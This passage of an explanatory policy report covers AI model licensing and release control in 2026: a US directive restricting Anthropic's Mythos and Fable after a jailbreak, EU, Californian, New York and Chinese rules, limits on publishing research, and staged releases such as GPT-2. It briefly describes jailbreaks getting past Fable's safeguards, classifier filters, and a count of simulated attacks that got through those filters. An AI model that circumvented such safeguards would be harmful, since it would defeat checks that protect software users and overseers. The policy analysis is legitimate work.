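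The directive may have relied on a different power. The National Law Review reports that it invoked controls on military-intelligence uses. These can restrict support for foreign spy agencies even when no product crosses a border, so the government need not settle what counts as an export. They don't obviously justify cutting off ordinary civilians in countries such as Canada. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, thought there were probably ways to apply the rules to remote access, but he could not tell which the government had used without seeing the letter.

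The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department had used one in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of a chip to China. It can send these letters without public notice, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its case produced no ruling. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access, according to a law-firm overview on Mondaq (2026).

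The same overview mentions that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can soon tell foreigners from Americans, a future directive could cut off only foreigners. Such a directive would do less damage in the United States, so the government might be more willing to issue it.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave reasons, mostly anonymously. The Atlantic Council cites one who told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another, who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. For GPT-5.6, officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments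 or criminals could use the models.

This is close to Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. The June order had also given agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter, and did not say publicly whether its own systems had become safer. Nineteen days is also very little time to secure a large government's computers.

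Whether the shutdown reduced the danger depends on what other models could do. Anthropic tested several less capable models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including Anthropic's small and cheap Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order to Anthropic did not affect, could do both. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

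*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the order did little for security, since it left GPT-5.5 on sale. GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, though Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. The article adds that the order gave OpenAI a commercial advantage and took a useful tool away from American defenders.

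The argument is convincing about the jailbreak that Amazon found, but less so about the model as a whole. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. A jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable would have given the public abilities that GPT-5.5 could not match. Nobody had found one, and Anthropic reports that government testers considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong. Officials who knew only that somebody had got past those safeguards might reasonably have wanted a few days to check. It is harder to see why they needed nearly three weeks, when Anthropic could quickly run the same tests on other models.

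### A licensing system without a licensing law

Critics of the shutdown disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model, but most dislike how it did so. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the shutdown "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. They were also already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, which makes it hard to rule out a grudge. In late February, the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

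The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. It worries that a president could use this power in secret, for example to give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The center opposes much of what the administration does, but even McGuire, who credits officials with taking the danger seriously, thought the shutdown showed that the voluntary system was in effect mandatory.

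No law makes the largest developers of closed models ask permission before releasing a model, but they have seen what may happen if they displease the government. They also lack the protections of a formal licensing system, in which an applicant can read the standard, expect a decision by some date, and usually appeal against a refusal. The Atlantic Council proposes adding these protections by law. Before suspending a model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal.

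The administration completed the framework in early August without adding the missing rules, and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared it would favour closed models that could be presented as government-approved.

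In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the Trump administration's AI testing framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. The White House then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In late September Trump had also gathered technology executives to sign a voluntary safety agreement. The 308-word agreement commits leading developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

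The government also has few people to do the testing. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the federal testing center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $12 million to train at the prices used earlier, so the center's annual budget would not cover reproducing even a fairly cheap model, let alone a frontier one.

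### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act sets published duties for companies but does not require approval before they release a model. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The law covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

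Providers have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, including commercially.

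Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open-source models above this threshold lose their exemption.

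The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which is important for efficient ones like Kimi K2.5.

The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The power to restrict or withdraw models resembles what the Commerce Department did in June, except that the law sets out in advance who can use it and on what grounds. It would be much harder to use against an open-weight model, because the Commission could order the provider to stop offering the file but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

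Under sensible guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Spending $21 to fine-tune a large model falls far below that threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

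Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but no official can block a release. The fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the law probably works more by making it embarrassing to break a published promise.

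SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in any later fine-tuning. Like the FRONTIER Act, it could therefore be read to cover a small firm that makes modest changes to a very large open-weight model, though that firm would be exempt from the duties that depend on revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

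The federal government could challenge both laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, and the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

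### China's registration rules

China comes closest to requiring a licence for release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The registration rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, but in practice the authorities expect it to finish registering before launch. They had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

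China's assessment of AI services focuses on the content they generate. Official technical requirements list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. The regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, says this gives the Chinese government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what they may say. It fears that US government vetting could develop the same way.

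The rules contain no compute threshold. A small chatbot for the public needs approval, while a huge model that a company uses only internally does not, even if it excels at cyberattacks. The rules are therefore a poor example of controlling dangerous capabilities, but they show that a determined government can make hundreds of companies submit their products for approval. This is easier because the companies want to sell to the public, which they cannot do in secret.

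### Whether any of these rules controls research

None of these laws restricts who may do AI research, so a student can test a new training method on eight rented chips without needing permission under any of them. The EU's Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research and, generally, research and testing before a model reaches the market. China's measures exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The American order disclaims any power to require permits for development.

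California's law applies at an earlier stage, because its definition of a frontier developer includes one that has only started training. A laboratory that trained a frontier model purely to study it could therefore have to report a serious incident. But it would not need permission to train the model, and few organisations can afford to train one. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, exempted academic research at accredited universities.

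The June directive came closer than any of these laws to controlling researchers. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, regardless of their job or length of service, from the model that some of them had helped to build. The rule applied to one company and two models, and those employees could still do other research. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for these employees and the first American customers.

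## Restricting the publication of AI research

Once a method for training AI models with less compute is public, anyone can use it, as the spread of the Muon optimizer showed. A government that wanted to stop advanced AI from becoming easier to build would therefore have to control the spread of research ideas as well as access to chips.

A single paper can have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at a rate of 3× a year. The same gain today would reduce the cost of a $208 million training run to $29 million for any developer, careful or careless.

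Nobody can reverse the publication of a method. Even if a journal retracts the paper, readers keep their copies and still know that the method works, which is often the expensive part to find out. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, publishing such a method helps a rival company much more than a student.

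### The case for openness and the case against

Publishing lets AI researchers, like other scientists, find one another's mistakes, avoid repeating work and build on results they did not pay for. Secrecy can also hide failure. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, recalls that in 2015 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research behind the blood-testing company Theranos. The company later turned out to be a fraud.

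*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) adds some reasons for openness that are specific to AI. A developer gets plenty of feedback on what its system can do but much less on whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outside critics could correct this, and they may care more about the public good than the developer's staff. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

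The main drawback of publishing AI research is that it makes the race to develop advanced AI closer. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a leading developer that has a working system but needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. It can wait if it has a long lead, but otherwise a less careful developer may overtake it. A leader faces the same problem if a safety measure makes its AI run a hundred times slower. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months, so a six-month pause would already use up most of a leader's advantage over them.

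The paper also bears on whether a small group could build advanced AI in a garage. If all research were secret, every group would have to make all the discoveries itself, which would strongly favour large groups, whereas if all research were public, a small group might need only the last missing idea. Openness therefore makes success by a small group more plausible, provided that the last step takes an idea and not a huge number of chips, which frontier AI currently requires.

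Bostrom's view of openness in AI development depends on what is shared. He thinks sharing safety techniques is plainly good, as long as it doesn't give away much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals. Announcing capabilities helps society prepare but may speed up the race to develop AI. Sharing science and code looks beneficial in the near term but risky close to the arrival of superintelligence. A developer could start open and close up later, but then its early openness wouldn't guarantee that it would eventually share the benefits. He calls these conclusions preliminary, and expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress.

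### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a piece of research leads to more misuse or less. They leave out the other benefits of science, so a paper that leads to more misuse might still be worth publishing.

How much publishing AI research helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what researchers publish. An idea helps skilled groups most, finished code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain only if a fix exists and people can adopt it cheaply.

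Software flaws do well on this test because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks do worse because their flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worst, since a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

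Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example. A software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and a program to detect fakes would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same result, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

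A cheaper training method fits this framework less well, because it is neither an attack nor a defence. It lets everyone train a better model for the same money. Unlike the centrifuge, it has many defensive uses, such as finding flaws in a hospital's software. Whether it helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on who was short of computing power before. Large software companies could already afford strong models, so most of the new users would be smaller organisations, and a few of those might be dangerous.

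### How much leading laboratories still publish

Companies already keep much of their AI research secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent and that companies disclosed little about how they were trained, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), which relays a report by Axios.

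Ioannidis and his team counted the scientific output of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They found that more than half had never played a leading role in a paper or preprint, and that all the unicorns together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40% of the unicorns' citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

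The study probably makes the industry look more secretive than it is. It left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now describe their models. DeepSeek's report on V3 gave enough detail for outsiders to calculate the training compute. The study also counted only unicorns, which excludes publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. *The Closing Window* notes that in 2026 frontier companies were still publishing research on training across distant sites, one of the subjects that a treaty limiting compute would most need to restrict.

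The incentives favour more secrecy. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in 许's article that nobody paid Google for it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about trade secrets.

Mertens and colleagues found that major developers get more out of their compute than small ones, and secrecy may already be part of the reason. A law requiring secrecy would change little for these companies, which already keep secrets. It would mainly affect universities, volunteers and the developers of open-weight models, who publish because they want to.

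### Earlier attempts to keep research secret

Physicists, rather than governments, began nuclear secrecy. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, scientists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Germany's bomb project had other problems, but withholding a single result can evidently matter when few people can find it.

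Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created, even if its creator is a private person or an academic. A 1954 revision gave industry access to more information in order to promote nuclear power, and officials have since declassified a good deal. Nine states now have nuclear weapons but, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. It is hard to tell how much secrecy has limited the spread of these weapons, because making a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas developing AI below the frontier involves no comparable barrier beyond the need for knowledge.

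The courts have directly considered born secrecy only once. In 1979 The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge forbade publication, reasoning that such information could endanger life and, with it, the right to free speech. About six months later a newspaper published a letter that revealed much the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine printed its article, so no higher court decided whether the judge's order was lawful.

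The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final ruling. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so Americans needed a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people can read. He sued, and a district court agreed that the code was speech. A panel of appeal judges sided with him in 1999, but their court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. By then, volunteers in Europe had already got around the controls, which did not cover printed books, by scanning the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilding it.

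The dispute over H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, concerned a more obvious danger. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American biosecurity board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Many flu experts objected that countries watching for dangerous mutations needed those details, and nobody had a workable way to share them with only the right people. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and dropped its request, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both within months. A rule that let only trusted researchers read certain AI papers would need a system for limiting who received them, which the virologists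 lacked.

### What American law would allow

Mark and Scher consider two policies: licensing the training or release of AI models, and classifying research as the Atomic Energy Act does. They think both are sound, but expect licensing to be much easier to defend in court.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher predict that courts will extend this protection to training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not to model weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

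A ban on publishing research would be a *prior restraint*, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from that case: whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the Progressive case, the government could point to an existing weapon. A paper on cheaper training, however, does no direct damage, since somebody would first have to build a model and misuse it. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans, and think a classification scheme could survive only if it covered narrow dangers for which the government had hard evidence. The hacking incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence of danger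 from models than from any particular paper.

If the First Amendment covers AI models, a licence is a restraint too, but courts accept licences with four safeguards. The law must set clear standards, the agency must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. Courts would then apply a test that depends on what the rule targets. If the rule limits what a model can do, regardless of the ideas the model expresses, the government must show that the rule is substantially linked to an important interest. If the rule targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

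Mark and Scher think a licence could pass even the stricter test. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that those groups were about to attack the United States, which suggests the government could also act on future dangers from AI. Biological weapons fit this precedent better than loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

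Administrative law restricts who can set up a licensing scheme. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher find that no agency has clear authority to license AI models or classify AI research. They doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act instead, because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

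Even with a new law, issuing the rules would be slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, a compute threshold in the draft would be about 4.5 times too high by the end of that period. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. This would help the agency keep up, but it would also remove the comment period, when a university could point out that a definition covers harmless work.

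The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to follow fair procedures and treat people equally, and the Fifth Amendment places similar duties on the federal government. A licensed developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before losing the licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing later, as when they seize diseased food. Equal-protection claims would probably fail unless the government singled out one developer for no rational reason.

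On this analysis, a licensing scheme is most likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress has explicitly authorised it and it has published standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Mark and Scher add that licences should expire unless the developer renews them, so that nobody gains a permanent entitlement. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had hardly any of these features.

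### Banning research that raises capability or weakens compute limits

A ban on publication would leave researchers free to make discoveries and use them in private, so some proposals would ban the research itself. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted targets research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or compute limits harder to enforce. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they worry that steady progress would shrink the computing clusters inspectors have to find, that a sudden advance could defeat the limits with little warning, and that a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

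It would be hard to define which research to ban. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful. A faster way to train a model that reads X-rays might also speed up the training of language models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves open what the law should ban and lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. The table gives some of the main ones.

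| Target | Possible checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants | Research can need very few chips |
| Known AI companies | Resident inspectors, automated review of code, approval of research plans | Inspectors must be sure that they see all the code |
| Declared data centres | Review of training runs for new methods, filters on what users ask models to do | Unknown chips escape the checks |
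| Spread of know-how | Better security for weights, methods and data | A secret may be short enough to remember |

Several of these have precedents. American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, though no state has ever used this right.

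Many experiments are small, which is a serious problem for enforcement. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 operations. That much computing costs about $2,100, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret group might want to use a large declared data centre to test a method at full scale, and inspectors reviewing the training code there could spot an unfamiliar one.

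Skilled researchers are scarce, which would help inspectors. Scher suggests that tens of thousands of researchers might matter to frontier research, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain that now takes about a year would take 10 to 100 years. Scher says this guess is speculative, and the work that continued might be the best-funded work, done in secret state programmes.

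Enforcement would be intrusive. Inspectors would oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, officials would read papers before publication, and undercover agents might offer people jobs on fake secret projects to see who accepted. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, compulsory review before publication would also face objections as a prior restraint on speech.

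Automated research would weaken many of these checks. Most secret projects today need both chips and rare experts, and experts talk to friends, change jobs and sometimes report their employers. Once AI systems can do the research, a project needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would then achieve much less, because fewer people would know about the project. Inspectors would also have to watch every cluster large enough to run such a model. Reading everything an AI system writes would raise fewer objections than reading a scientist's messages, but inspectors could do this only on chips they can reach.

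Scher therefore considers ways to keep models from becoming good at AI research, such as a rule that computer code may make up no more than 5% of a model's training data. Models trained under such a rule would lose much of what customers now pay for, and the rule would have to take effect before anyone had trained a model that could automate AI research. *The Closing Window* counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it could do no direct harm.

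## Choosing how to release a powerful model

If no law controls who may use a model, the company that trained it decides. The company can keep the model for its own staff, publish the weights, or choose something in between. OpenAI faced this choice in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote well enough to raise fears about fake news. Anthropic faced it in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could find ways to break into computers.

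### What the developer can see, change and take back

| Release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everything its staff do with the model, if it keeps records | Anything | Everything, unless thieves have copied the weights |
| Selected partners, through the developer's servers | Each partner's requests | The model, its safeguards and each partner's permissions | One partner's access, or everyone's |
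| Hosted access for the public | Users' requests, but often not who the users really are | The model and its safeguards | All access, though customers may have come to depend on it |
| Open weights | Almost nothing after the download | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

In a staged release, a developer moves down this table slowly, either by publishing a small version before a large one, as OpenAI did, or by gradually giving more people access, as Anthropic did. The delay is useful only if the developer learns something at each stage and can still stop.

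Monitoring also depends on keeping records, and many business customers don't want the developer to keep them. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, because some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automatic checks run on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

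### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could extend an opening sentence into several paragraphs of plausible prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

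Outside partners did much of the research. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that misclassified 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

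In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. The delay might have prevented some misuse, but it's more likely that the model was too unreliable to be worth misusing, since no wave of fake news followed the full release either.

The delay could also work for only so long, because other people could build the same model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-sized copy. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, close to what OpenAI's own training run had cost. Anyone could therefore download a rough equivalent more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version.

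Many researchers had objected from the start. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction among academics who work on language was largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was holding it back to get press attention. They were right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. But OpenAI also described the exercise as a test case for later, more powerful models, and a fairly harmless model was a sensible choice for that.

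Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, used 42 interviews with AI researchers, conducted between 2019 and 2021, to study how concern about risk changes the way they share their work. Researchers normally publish their code and models so that others can check the results. A released model therefore has a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because other scientists treat it as a finding to verify, even though anyone can use it as a machine. Shevlane calls any arrangement that determines who may use what knowledge a *knowledge-control regime*, a term from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner. Examples include patents, military secrecy and the custom of publishing at conferences.

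Shevlane found some minor successes but slow progress overall, and argues that new restrictions have an insecure footing in the scientific field. When GPT-2's release was delayed, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their largest text generator, and the company Hugging Face held back its version of GPT-2. But they did so voluntarily, and a single group that disagreed could end the delay for everybody.

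Shevlane's second case, GPT-3, needed less cooperation. In 2020 OpenAI kept the model's weights private and let people use it through OpenAI's servers. This suited customers as well as OpenAI, because most users could not run a model with 175 billion parameters themselves. Few outsiders could afford to train a copy. The third case was a set of new ethics requirements for conference papers.

### Mythos and Fable in 2026

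On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automatic tests had run five million times without finding anything wrong. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them.

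Under Project Glasswing, 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to defend their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic had better grounds for restricting Claude Mythos than OpenAI had for holding back its text generator in 2019. OpenAI was guessing how people might use its model, whereas Anthropic could point to real software flaws that the owners had since fixed. Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

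Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but the project had only about 200 members.

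In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release. One week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position since April.

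The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check requests to Fable for signs of hacking, risky biology or attempts at distillation. When they find any, an older and weaker model answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected most requests about biology and chemistry, including ordinary ones. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity filters.

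Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access in a more regular way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced Glasswing with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains who qualifies:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software. Businesses, universities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
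- *Red Team Access* adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Reviews may take weeks, and individuals cannot apply.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and the like. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks. For a user outside the programme, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, four of the 50 succeeded, and with Red Team Access, 34 did. A developer that hosts a model can therefore make it nearly useless for attacks for some customers and very good at them for others, while a developer that publishes the weights has to choose one version for everybody.

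### Estimating what a release adds

How much harm a release causes depends on what attackers could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a procedure. The assessor names a specific threat, measures the existing risk and defences, estimates how much risk the release would add and how hard that would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They thought that open models then added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, but a good deal to the risk of people making fake sexual images of real people.

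For example, a developer might apply it to a model like Mythos Preview, assuming open-weight rivals are six months behind, which is about their recent lag in cyber capabilities.

The threat of "cyberattacks" is too vague to measure. A better description is that a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that hospitals run, breaks in, and demands a ransom.

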